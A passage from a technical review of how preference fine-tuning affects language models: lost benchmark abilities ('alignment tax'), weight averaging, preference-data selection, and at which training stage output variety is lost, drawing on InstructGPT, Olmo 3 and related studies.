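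InstructGPT does not show the same benefit from size. With examples in the prompt, plain PPO lowered the translation score by about 10 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 6 at 6 billion and 13 at 175 billion. The SQuADv2 losses at the same sizes were about 11, 10 and 18 points. The two teams used different models, preference data and tests, so their results need not conflict, but preference-based fine-tuning clearly can cause large losses in a large model.

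### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared more ways to reduce the tax. Their main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first applied SFT using conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, then used rejection sampling to train the model on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the model was trained on the selected answers. They measured the tax relative to the SFT model, not the base model, so it excludes any abilities lost during SFT.

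As the reward rose, scores for French translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on four question-answering tests that the study groups as common sense rose at first and then fell. Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added parameters all reduced the losses, but they reduced the reward as well. The best trade-off came from a very simple method, which averages the weights from before and after RLHF:

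averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

If a weight was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.80 after it, averaging the two with an α of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.56. Lin and colleagues averaged all the weights in the model's linear layers this way. The result is one model of the same size, and a developer can try different values of α without retraining.

This can give a model that does better than one partway between the two. Lin and colleagues explain why by considering the features each model relies on. Suppose both models judge the same property of a sentence, each by following the majority of a different set of three clues. Every clue is independently right 80% of the time. Each model is then right about 90% of the time, and a model that uses all six clues, guessing when they are tied, is right about 94% of the time.

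This works only if both sets of clues are relevant to the same judgement. Lin and colleagues argue that this is most likely in a network's early layers, which handle things like word meaning that nearly every task requires. To test this, they divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first block improved both the reward and the ability scores. This result supports their explanation, although their theory describes a much simpler model.

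They then let α differ between the three blocks and chose the values that best preserved the reward for a given average α, which improved the trade-off further. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model already trained with DPO, reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a set of reference answers 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1%. These gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate the tax.

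They recommend an α of 0.2, which they say reduces the tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of RLHF's change to the weights. If the reward doesn't fall as a result, RLHF changed the weights much more than it needed to.

Lin and colleagues also tested replay, training again on a sample of earlier data, as PPO-ptx does. Even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data, replay did better than averaging only on reading comprehension, and did worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the sample, well under 1% of a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, was too small to represent every ability. A stronger KL penalty in PPO reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. These findings are compatible with the InstructGPT results, because Ouyang's team compared mixing in pretraining data with the KL penalty and did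 not try averaging.

### Choosing which preferences to train on

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Kim, Lian and colleagues looked for the cause of lost abilities in the preference data. They ran DPO on two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Both were already fully trained assistants, so the study measures only the loss from further preference training, not the whole loss since pretraining.

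Their method, BALIGN, gives each preference pair a risk score with three parts:

- How strongly the model already favours one answer, measured by the difference in average log-probability per token. If it already favours the preferred answer, training changes the weights but teaches little. If it strongly favours the rejected one, reversing that takes a large change.
- How much the two answers differ in length. A large difference can dominate the training signal without saying much about quality.
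- How similar the pair's vocabulary is to that of general-ability tests, where the updates are more likely to interfere with existing skills.

To check these ideas, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by each part separately and trained a Llama model on each fifth of the data. The average score over five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following fell by 0.1 points after training on the pairs where the model's preference between the two responses was weakest, and by 3.5 points where it was strongest. For length, the corresponding losses were 0.4 and 2.2 points. Similar vocabulary did not increase forgetting, although this was the stated reason for including it. The model did learn less about the preferences from pairs with similar vocabulary.

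BALIGN then keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest combined risk. In the table, "loss" is the fall in the average ability score, and "gain" is the rise in the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Both are in percentage points.

| Model and preferences | All pairs: loss / gain | Random 5%: loss / gain | BALIGN's 5%: loss / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
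| Llama, helpfulness | 5.4 / 3.8 | 2.1 / 3.2 | 0.9 / 4.6 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.4 / 8.7 | 1.1 / 7.0 | 0.9 / 10.8 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.3 / 3.3 | 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.5 / 8.1 | 0.7 / 3.5 | 0.1 / 8.4 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoided more than half of the loss of abilities in every case, so much of the reduction comes from training on less data. Selection matters more for the gain from preference training. On Qwen's harmlessness data, the random sample produced less than half of the gain from using all pairs, while BALIGN's sample produced slightly more than all pairs did. This suggests that much ordinary preference data damages the model's abilities without teaching it much.

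The gain, though, is in how the model ranks answers that someone else wrote, so it doesn't establish that the model's own answers improved. Kim and colleagues also tuned their settings on a reserved part of the same five tests, so the advantage may be smaller for abilities outside them.

### What open recipes do now

The DPO runs in the BALIGN study used no pretraining text and replayed no SFT data. The study used general-ability text only to calculate the similarity scores. The runs still had DPO's built-in KL penalty, and a larger β generally preserved more ability but weakened preference learning.

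Outsiders who fine-tune an existing model often cannot replay its pretraining data because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the developers of most models do not release it. Kim and colleagues mention substitutes such as rehearsal on text the model has written, though researchers have mostly studied these for SFT.

The open recipe for Olmo 3 mixes the two kinds of data earlier, by including assistant-like text late in pretraining. Its RLVR stage also drops the KL penalty that Tülu 3 kept. But RLVR uses no preferences, so this doesn't mean developers have dropped the penalty from preference training.

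These examples are too few to show whether PPO-ptx has gone out of use. Companies that keep their recipes private may still mix pretraining text or SFT examples into the preference stage. The 2022 results are a good reason to consider mixing, but current base models differ so much from GPT-3 that the best coefficients will have changed, and perhaps the need for mixing as well.

### Lost abilities and abilities that are harder to elicit

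A model that scores lower on a test may still have the ability being tested but no longer use it in response to the same prompt. For example, the correct answer to a DROP question about the second-largest age group might be "25 to 44". If a model replies "People aged 25 to 44 were second", a simple count of shared words gives the reply an F1 score of 60%, although it is right. Training a model to write full sentences could therefore lower its score without making it any worse at reading.

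In the InstructGPT results, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model scored 15.8 on DROP without examples, far below GPT-3's 27.5. With four solved passages in the prompt, it scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. SFT had apparently changed what the model did by default but left the ability intact.

Plain PPO looks worse by the same test. Adding examples to the prompt raised its DROP score from 13.1 to 27.8, still well below GPT-3's. Its translation score rose only from 24.2 to 26.6, while GPT-3 scored 39.9. These results make a real loss of ability more likely but don't prove it, because another prompt might have worked better.

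A stricter test would be to retrain the model briefly on the missing task. If a few dozen examples restored the old score, most of the ability must still have been in the weights. Another way to quantify this would be to measure the length of the shortest program that restores the ability, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did for abilities from pretraining. Weight averaging can't show whether the fine-tuned model kept the ability, because it puts back part of the old weights, and a recovered score may come entirely from them.

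A developer can recover a hidden ability with better prompts or a little training, whereas a lost one requires more data or the old weights. But an ability that needs an expert prompt is not much use to the user. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a request in Swedish for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied in Swedish but ignored the request, while InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English.

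### Why a stable score is not evidence of variety

All these methods aim to preserve test scores, but a model can keep its scores while its answers become uniform. Ouyang and colleagues generated their test answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Kim and colleagues did the same, and for multiple-choice questions they compared the probabilities of the given options. Neither procedure measures how much a model's answers would vary over repeated sampling. In the earlier example with ten good answers, a model that divides its probability evenly among them and a model that always gives the same one would both get full marks.

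Mixing in pretraining text doesn't guarantee varied answers, because a model can learn to predict a varied corpus well and still respond to users' requests in a uniform way.

One result in the InstructGPT paper hints at such a split. On CrowS-Pairs, a bias test, the model chooses between two sentences that differ mainly in the person or group they mention. The researchers measure the entropy of that choice, where 1 bit is an even split. Without an instruction, the average entropy was 0.41 for GPT-3, 0.33 for plain PPO and 0.41 for PPO-ptx. With an instruction to be respectful, it was 0.36, 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing in pretraining text therefore restored GPT-3's average entropy when there was no instruction, but not when the model was told to be respectful. Choosing between two given sentences is a very small part of what people mean by variety, so answering the question would take experiments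 that sample many answers from the same model at each stage of training.

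## At which training stage output variety is lost

Before several teams sampled many answers from models at different stages of training, people commonly assumed that RLHF was the stage that made answers uniform. One influential source of this belief was a blog post about a model that turned out never to have gone through RLHF.

### A mistaken diagnosis

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as janus, compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model that followed instructions. When janus asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, saying that there was no one answer to the question. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with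 slightly more on 42.

Raising the temperature didn't bring the variety back. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed. At 1.9 they still followed the usual template at first, but soon turned into nonsense. A higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more probable, including nonsensical ones, so it doesn't selectively restore the sensible answers that training has suppressed. janus also changed answers partway through and let the model continue, but the model usually accommodated the change and then returned to nearly the same closing sentence.

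The post originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. janus added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. By then janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and none had questioned whether it was trained with RLHF.

OpenAI had instead fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to imitate sample answers that people had rated highly, a method similar to SFT. The correction therefore rules out RLHF as the cause in this case, but human preferences could still have contributed through the choice of answers.

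*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a follow-up from Conjecture, the company where janus had done the work, tested text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF. It reports that this model did not concentrate its answers on 97. Across four prompts asking for a random number, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than the fine-tuned models'. The post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF may have preserved entropy, since ordinary SFT has no such penalty.

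This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. Four prompts that ask for a number are a very small sample, and one commenter objected that text-davinci-003 wrote much more uniform poems than text-davinci-002 did. The commenter also pointed out that whole outputs can converge even when entropy at each token stays high. janus's post has an example from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI when a team there accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt, which could happen even if the model had many choices at every word.

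Readers of the follow-up also pointed out that the baseline was wrong. The post had first compared the two fine-tuned models with davinci, but both descended from another base model, code-davinci-002. Adding code-davinci-002 changed little, except that one striking case of a base model with very low entropy disappeared.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) later measured variety in token predictions separately from variety in whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. But the older explanation still appears on the gwern.net page *Generative AI mode collapse*, which describes the loss of variety as a side effect of "preference-learning approaches like RLHF".

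### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful comparison of stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They applied SFT, RLHF and best-of-N sampling to models for summarisation and instruction following, then tested how well each method worked on inputs unlike the training data and how varied the outputs were.

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied outputs, both within a prompt and across prompts. Variety within a prompt is low if the model keeps giving similar answers to the same request. Variety across prompts is low if its answers to different requests resemble each other, perhaps because they all have the same tone or structure.

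Variety across prompts matters because a model can give varied answers to each prompt and still give similar answers to different prompts. Most later studies would miss this because they measure only variety within a prompt. The wedding-party model is an extreme case of low variety across prompts.

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so their result is direct evidence that preference-based fine-tuning can remove variety that remains after SFT. It does not show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

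### Three lines from one base model

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues traced variety all the way from a base model to finished assistants. They used 13 released versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, which form three lines:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT data was about as large but came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and RLVR followed here as well.
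- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO. Their developers applied RLVR directly to the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They used a temperature of 0.6 throughout and measured only the final answers, after removing the written-out reasoning. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

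| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety in both lines that included it. DPO had a small effect on the Think models and a much larger one on the Instruct models. Karouzos and colleagues think the effect on the Think models was small because SFT had left them with little variety to lose. When a model's preferred and rejected answers are already alike, DPO has little difference to learn from.

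The model lost variety in meaning more than in wording. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to about 0.80 in the finished Think model, while embedding distance, which measures difference in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score, or effective number of different answers, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

### What the Olmo comparison cannot separate

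The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model that had already gone through SFT, not from the base model. The 38-point drop is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT. The Think round cut variety from 100% to 38%, and the Instruct round raised it to 62%. Variety then fell to 39% after DPO and finally to 34%.

Seen this way, DPO removed almost all the variety that the broader SFT data had restored. It removed about 37% of the remaining variety in the Instruct line and 11% in the Think line. The largest single loss in the history of both lines still came from the same round of SFT on answers from two models.

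The results also differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the embedding distance at each stage of the Instruct line, in the order the stages were actually run. XSum is a news summarization task, and PRISM contains questions about contested values.

| Task | Base | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.451 | 0.090 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
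| TruthfulQA | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 |
| PRISM | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |

On news summaries and TruthfulQA, the second round of SFT restored a lot of variety and DPO removed most of it again. On school mathematics, DPO increased variety, and RLVR then removed variety equal to 37% of the base model's level. On stories and contested questions, where people probably care most about variety, the first round of SFT removed most of it. The broader data in the second round restored little, so DPO had little left to remove.

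The last stage in every line is RLVR, which uses no preferences, so its effects aren't evidence for or against RLHF. Neither is the 93% that the RL-Zero models kept, because those models were rewarded for things like correct mathematics, working code or following instructions. A reward model fitted to human preferences might reduce a base model's output variety far more.

The RL-Zero models also kept their variety partly because they hadn't changed much. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, about the same as the base model. An automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. The finished Think and Instruct models won 97% of such comparisons, so developers probably wouldn't accept RL-Zero training as a way to preserve variety.

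Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to the breadth of the SFT data, and recommend using answers from many models when variety matters. Their explanation is plausible, but the two SFT datasets also differ in subject matter and format. The DPO data differ too, and the Instruct line used about 60,000 more pairs. An experiment that changed only the number of source models would provide much stronger evidence.

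### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers to distinguish a real loss of variety from the removal of varied mistakes. For each model, they computed the embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, and then among only the correct answers when there were at least two.

On GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the finished Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061, or about 65% of the total. The other 35% comes from the removal of errors. The researchers count an answer as correct if its final result is right, so the variety among correct answers is in how a model explains or reaches that result.

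Karouzos and colleagues found that the share of the loss of output variety that comes from narrowing among correct answers varies widely by task. It is 83% on IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable constraints, and 57–64% on mathematics. For code, it is 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a similar set.

These percentages are uncertain. The scores in the paper's appendix imply about 62%, not 38%, for the finished Instruct model on MBPP, though the contrast between IFEval and HumanEval holds with either figure. The method also compares the models on different prompts, because a base model gets at least two correct answers only on problems that are fairly easy for it, while a finished model does so on many more. The base model's HumanEval figure is probably based on few problems.

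Comparing models with the same accuracy avoids part of this problem. One RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The distance among correct answers was 0.119 for the RL-Zero model and 0.055 for the Think model. Errors can't explain this difference, so at least some of the narrowing is real.

The measure can also show when a model has kept variety mostly in its mistakes, which total variety alone would not reveal. One RL-Zero model trained for longer on code solved about two thirds of HumanEval problems. The distance among all its answers was 0.439, slightly more than the base model's 0.411, but the distance among its correct answers was only 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model.

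### Similarity before preference training

The Olmo 3 results suggest that SFT causes most of the loss. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the cause lies earlier, because a model learns a bias toward certain answers in pretraining and fine-tuning only reveals it.

They first sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 to each of 100 open-ended prompts from four models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from Tülu 3. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same prompt, where 1 means identical in meaning.

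| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Answers were already similar after SFT, before any preference training. Later training made answers more alike in general, but the prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT also had the most uniform answers after DPO and RLVR. Rank correlations between stages were 0.87 to 0.99.

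Fortier and colleagues describe the effect of DPO as modest, which seems fair for Olmo 3. But DPO had a clear effect on Tülu 3, reducing the distance between its answers (1 minus their similarity) by about a third in both sizes, from 0.294 to 0.198 in the smaller model.

The high similarity after SFT is also hard to interpret on its own. Two answers to the same question share a topic, so their similarity will be well above zero even if their ideas differ. The researchers also took their prompts from a set already known to produce similar answers. Most importantly, they left the base models out of this comparison, because a base model needs a special prompt to answer at all. Without them, the table can't show whether SFT created the similarity or whether it was already there.

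### Planting metaphors in the fine-tuning data

Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples from the LIMA dataset and 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". None of these metaphors were about the five test topics, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then sampled 100 metaphors from the model for each topic.

For most topics, the model clearly favoured one image. It usually described time as a river, nostalgia as a photograph and doubt as a shadow. On average, the favoured image accounted for 39% of the answers. Since the fine-tuning data did not cover these topics, Fortier and colleagues conclude that the preferences most likely came from pretraining.

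Next they added a single metaphor per topic to the training data and repeated the process:

- When the added metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic, and to 69% on average.
- When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12% of answers.
- When it used an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich or doubt as a piece of sushi, the image did not take hold. The old favourite remained the most common answer, at 32% on average.

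Full fine-tuning gave much the same result as the initial method, which trains only a small set of added weights. The implausible images never appeared in the full fine-tuning test.

SFT can introduce a new favourite metaphor, but this takes more data than strengthening an existing one. Fortier and colleagues found that one copy in the training data was enough for the river metaphor, while the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times. The sandwich result weakens their earlier conclusion that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

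Five to seven copies are less than 1% of this small dataset, but the model went through the data about 14 times, so it saw the sentence roughly 70 to 100 times. It isn't clear how this compares with a real dataset of millions of examples, where one source model may use the same image in many slightly different sentences. The researchers note that they didn't test broad changes to the fine-tuning data, the kind of change that separates Olmo 3's two lines.

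### Convergence in base models

Fortier and colleagues then looked for the same favourites in three base models, Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, using three kinds of prompt. One introduced a metaphor about the topic and left the model to complete it. Another first gave three well-known metaphors, such as love as a battlefield. The last began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant would.

The completions were varied with the simple prompt, but with the assistant prompt, 87% of Llama's completions compared time to a river, and 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen's compared it to a thief. The effect was weaker for other topics, such as nostalgia, where the most common image appeared in only 30% of Llama's completions and 16% of Qwen's. The three well-known metaphors also made the completions more alike, though generally less than the assistant prompt did.

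A base model can give very uniform answers without any fine-tuning, but the examples in the prompt had a large effect on how uniform they were. With clichéd examples, 99% of Llama's metaphors for time were rivers or thieves. With less conventional examples, this fell to 29%, and the remaining metaphors used 26 different images. The base model could produce many different images, and the prompt affected which ones it used.

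These results may also not reflect pretraining on ordinary human text alone, since current base models have often seen assistant-like text as well. Fortier and colleagues suggest this may be why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models. They did not analyse the training corpora directly, and in a preliminary check, an image's frequency in the corpus was not enough to predict whether it would dominate.

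### Prompts, temperature and the choice of baseline

The measured loss depends heavily on how one prompts the base model. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Think models lost 62% of the base model's variety in SFT. If an assistant-style prompt already makes the base model's output more uniform, the same SFT model will seem to have lost less. The metaphor experiments suggest that this effect could be large for some open-ended requests, but nobody has repeated the Olmo comparison with different base-model prompts.

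Prompting the base model with a plain prompt shows how much variety it has available, while an assistant prompt shows how much it produces when it already sounds like an assistant. Someone who wants a brainstorming tool may reasonably choose the plain prompt as the baseline, but measuring both would help determine whether the fine-tuning itself caused the loss.

Prompts affect fine-tuned models too. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think models' reasoning by giving them an empty reasoning section, and concluded that this did not bring back variety on any task. That is roughly true for most tasks, but not for summaries, according to their own scores. For the finished Think model, embedding distance on Reddit summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On one set of news summaries, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model.

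The summaries also got worse without reasoning. An automatic judge preferred the Think model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning, but only 50% of the time without it. Some of the regained variety may therefore consist of poor summaries. Still, the result gives reason to doubt the paper's broader claim that changes made when the model is used cannot recover variety.

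Temperature matters much less. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for all models, although the developers recommend 1.0 and a stricter cut-off for unlikely tokens for the base model. Compared with the recommended settings, this lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11% on average. That is small next to the reported loss of 62% and, if anything, means the loss is slightly understated. In the metaphor study, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced the average share of the most common image from 39% to 28%, but the most common image stayed the same for each of the five topics.

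### Whether fine-tuning data or pretraining is to blame

Most of the evidence from the two studies is compatible. Pretraining could make some answers much easier to converge on than others, while the fine-tuning data determine how far the model converges and on which of those answers. That would explain why adding one river metaphor had a large effect and adding one sandwich metaphor had none.

It would also explain why favourites sometimes change. With the assistant prompt, the Olmo 3 base model usually compared time to a thief. In the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print, the same model compares time to a river after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Llama's favourites for nostalgia, language and hope also changed when the researchers fine-tuned it. Such changes would be surprising if SFT only revealed an already dominant preference. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model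 may have several favourites and that different data bring out different ones.

Karouzos and colleagues expect more varied SFT data to reduce the steepest loss, while Fortier and colleagues doubt that it is a direct solution. The second round of SFT in the Instruct line supports Karouzos and colleagues, because it raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level in a model that had already become uniform. Results from a few planted metaphors are weak evidence about a change of that size.

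But the recovery did not last. Both lines finished with about a third of the base model's variety, and Karouzos and colleagues infer that the SFT data affect when a model loses variety more than how much it loses in total. The two lines could have ended at the same level because pretraining fixed the limit, or because the Instruct models inherited it from the Think model they started from. Training a separate Instruct line directly from the base model could distinguish these explanations.

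### How much blame is left for preference training

Preference training is only one cause of lost variety in these models, and in Olmo 3 it isn't the largest. In the Think line, DPO accounted for 4 of the 62 points lost between the base model and the finished assistant. Someone who compared only those two models might attribute the whole loss to preference training.

Preference training also reduces variety. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced it compared with SFT. DPO cut the distance between Tülu 3's answers by about a third, and removed slightly more than a third of the variety left in the Olmo 3 Instruct line. Preference training tends to remove the most variety where a lot remains after SFT. This is consistent with the formula for the optimum, which starts from the reference model's probabilities.

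Even if Fortier and colleagues are right that favourites come from pretraining, preference training might still make them dominant. A base model that compares time to a river in some contexts and to a rubber band in others gives its user a choice. A slight typicality bias among annotators could be enough to remove that choice by training the model to use "river" in nearly every context.

None of these experiments applied preference-based fine-tuning directly to a base model, as the RL-Zero line did with verifiable rewards. Without SFT in between, any loss of variety would be due to the preferences and the training method alone. Researchers would need a prompt that made the base model answer questions reasonably well, and they would have to use the same prompt before and after training.

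## How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

A fall in variety is a loss only if some of the missing answers were good. A base model's samples include false claims, broken code and text that ignores the question, and removing these makes the remaining samples more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated errors from correct answers, and their results suggest that removing errors accounts for less than a fifth of the fall on some tasks and most of it on others. Losing variety among acceptable answers may also be harmless, because for some requests one answer is better than a varied set.

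### When one answer should replace many

OpenAI wanted text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked as well as it could. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model assigns it a probability of 80%. In the discussion of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Paul Christiano argued that the model should then say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the other 20%.

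For questions of fact he is clearly right. If the 80% is accurate, a model that answers in proportion is correct 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always says "yes" is correct 80% of the time. Answering "probably" is better than either, because each user learns the likely answer and how far to trust it. When a model answers in proportion, a user who gets "no" can't tell that the model gave "yes" four times the probability.

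Christiano doubted that text-davinci-002 was good enough to do this, and expected it to say "yes" every time. A fine-tuned model that always says "yes" loses information along with variety, because we can no longer estimate its uncertainty from its token probabilities or by counting its answers over many samples, as we can with a base model. Agreement between samples on a factual question is therefore an improvement only if the answer itself expresses the model's doubt.

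He also named cases where variety is useful, such as when a user picks a favourite from several completions, or when a method has the model reason several times and takes a majority vote. Variety also matters in stories, because one story can't stand in for ten different ones the way "probably" can stand in for a mixture of "yes" and "no". Rolls of a fair die should be evenly spread, but when janus asked text-davinci-002 for a roll, it strongly favoured the highest number. It did much better when janus had it imitate a Python interpreter, so it could still produce a fairly even spread but didn't by default.

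Christiano guessed that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to give its most likely answer wherever it can, since that answer is usually the most reasonable. This habit helps with factual questions but does harm when the model is asked to simulate a dice roll. The usual form of preference training has no good way to correct the habit, because the reward model scores one answer at a time. If one joke scores slightly higher than all the others, telling it to every user earns the highest reward. People also care about the whole set of answers, and Christiano thought that a model might need orders of magnitude more labels to learn a sensible random strategy from such rewards.

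Another commenter applied the same point to the KL penalty. If developers choose its strength by having people judge single answers for accuracy, they will choose a setting that suits factual questions. If evaluators instead saw three story ideas from each model at once, developers would probably choose a setting that pushes the model less towards one answer.

### Variety among usable outputs

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuned models produce less variety when only good outputs count. They took 108 problems from programming competitions and removed the task, leaving only a description of the input, an example and an empty function to fill in. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem and could write any program that handled the input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something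 on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the test inputs. For 100 creative-writing prompts, a GPT model judged the stories' quality and similarity.

The models were base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The table compares SFT models with those that Shypula and colleagues class as preference-tuned. Each number is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large. A positive number means the preference-tuned models scored higher.

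| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Variety in meaning, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Variety in meaning, counting quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference-tuned models look less varied than SFT models on the usual kind of diversity measure, but more varied on one that takes quality into account. They scored higher on the second measure because they wrote many more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, they repeated themselves more than the SFT models did (d = −1.31).

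This advantage may depend on the number of samples. Suppose one model writes valid programs 90% of the time but chooses evenly among only 10 of them, while another writes valid programs 30% of the time and chooses evenly among 100. After 32 attempts, each will have produced about nine different valid programs. After 320, the first will have produced 10 and the second about 62. Shypula and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts and recommend testing whether some models run out of new programs sooner than others.

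The result also depends on how the measure combines quality with variety. The score for a pair of stories is the quality of the first times the quality of the second times the difference between the stories. If both qualities rise from 0.5 to 0.9 while the difference falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the score still rises from 0.15 to 0.32. The judge rated the preference-tuned models' stories as more alike, so these models scored higher only because the judge also rated their stories as much better. Someone who can easily throw away weak stories might prefer the SFT model.

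The measure for programs has a different weakness. The paper's formula counts a working program and a broken one as a fully different pair. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and also wrote 16 broken programs would therefore score 0.52 out of 1, although it had found only one usable solution.

All the SFT models come from the Tülu families, and Shypula and colleagues avoided pairing Tülu models with Meta's own assistants. Their comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning therefore rests on Tülu 3 models, which went through DPO and then RLVR, a method that does not use preferences. The comparison of SFT with DPO is a better test of preference training. DPO raised quality-adjusted variety substantially for stories (d = 0.96), but the increase for programs was smaller (0.39) and not statistically significant. The evidence that preference training itself increases usable variety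 is thus fairly good for stories, if one trusts the judge, and weak for programs.

### One long answer instead of many short ones

When people disagree on a question, a model can also preserve variety by putting several views into one answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that earlier assistants largely preserved variety this way. In terms they take from Sorensen and colleagues, a model has distributional pluralism if different samples express different views, and Overton pluralism if a single answer presents the range of reasonable views.

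The researchers compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat, which had gone through SFT and RLHF. They also tested the base model with a prompt containing instructions and three sample exchanges. They used 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. Self-similarity is the average share of word stems that two answers have in common. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

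| Model | Helpfulness, controversial | Self-similarity, controversial | Helpfulness, open-ended | Self-similarity, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 3.08 | 0.11 |
| Base with sample exchanges | 4.00 | 0.23 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
| Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 4.94 | 0.34 |

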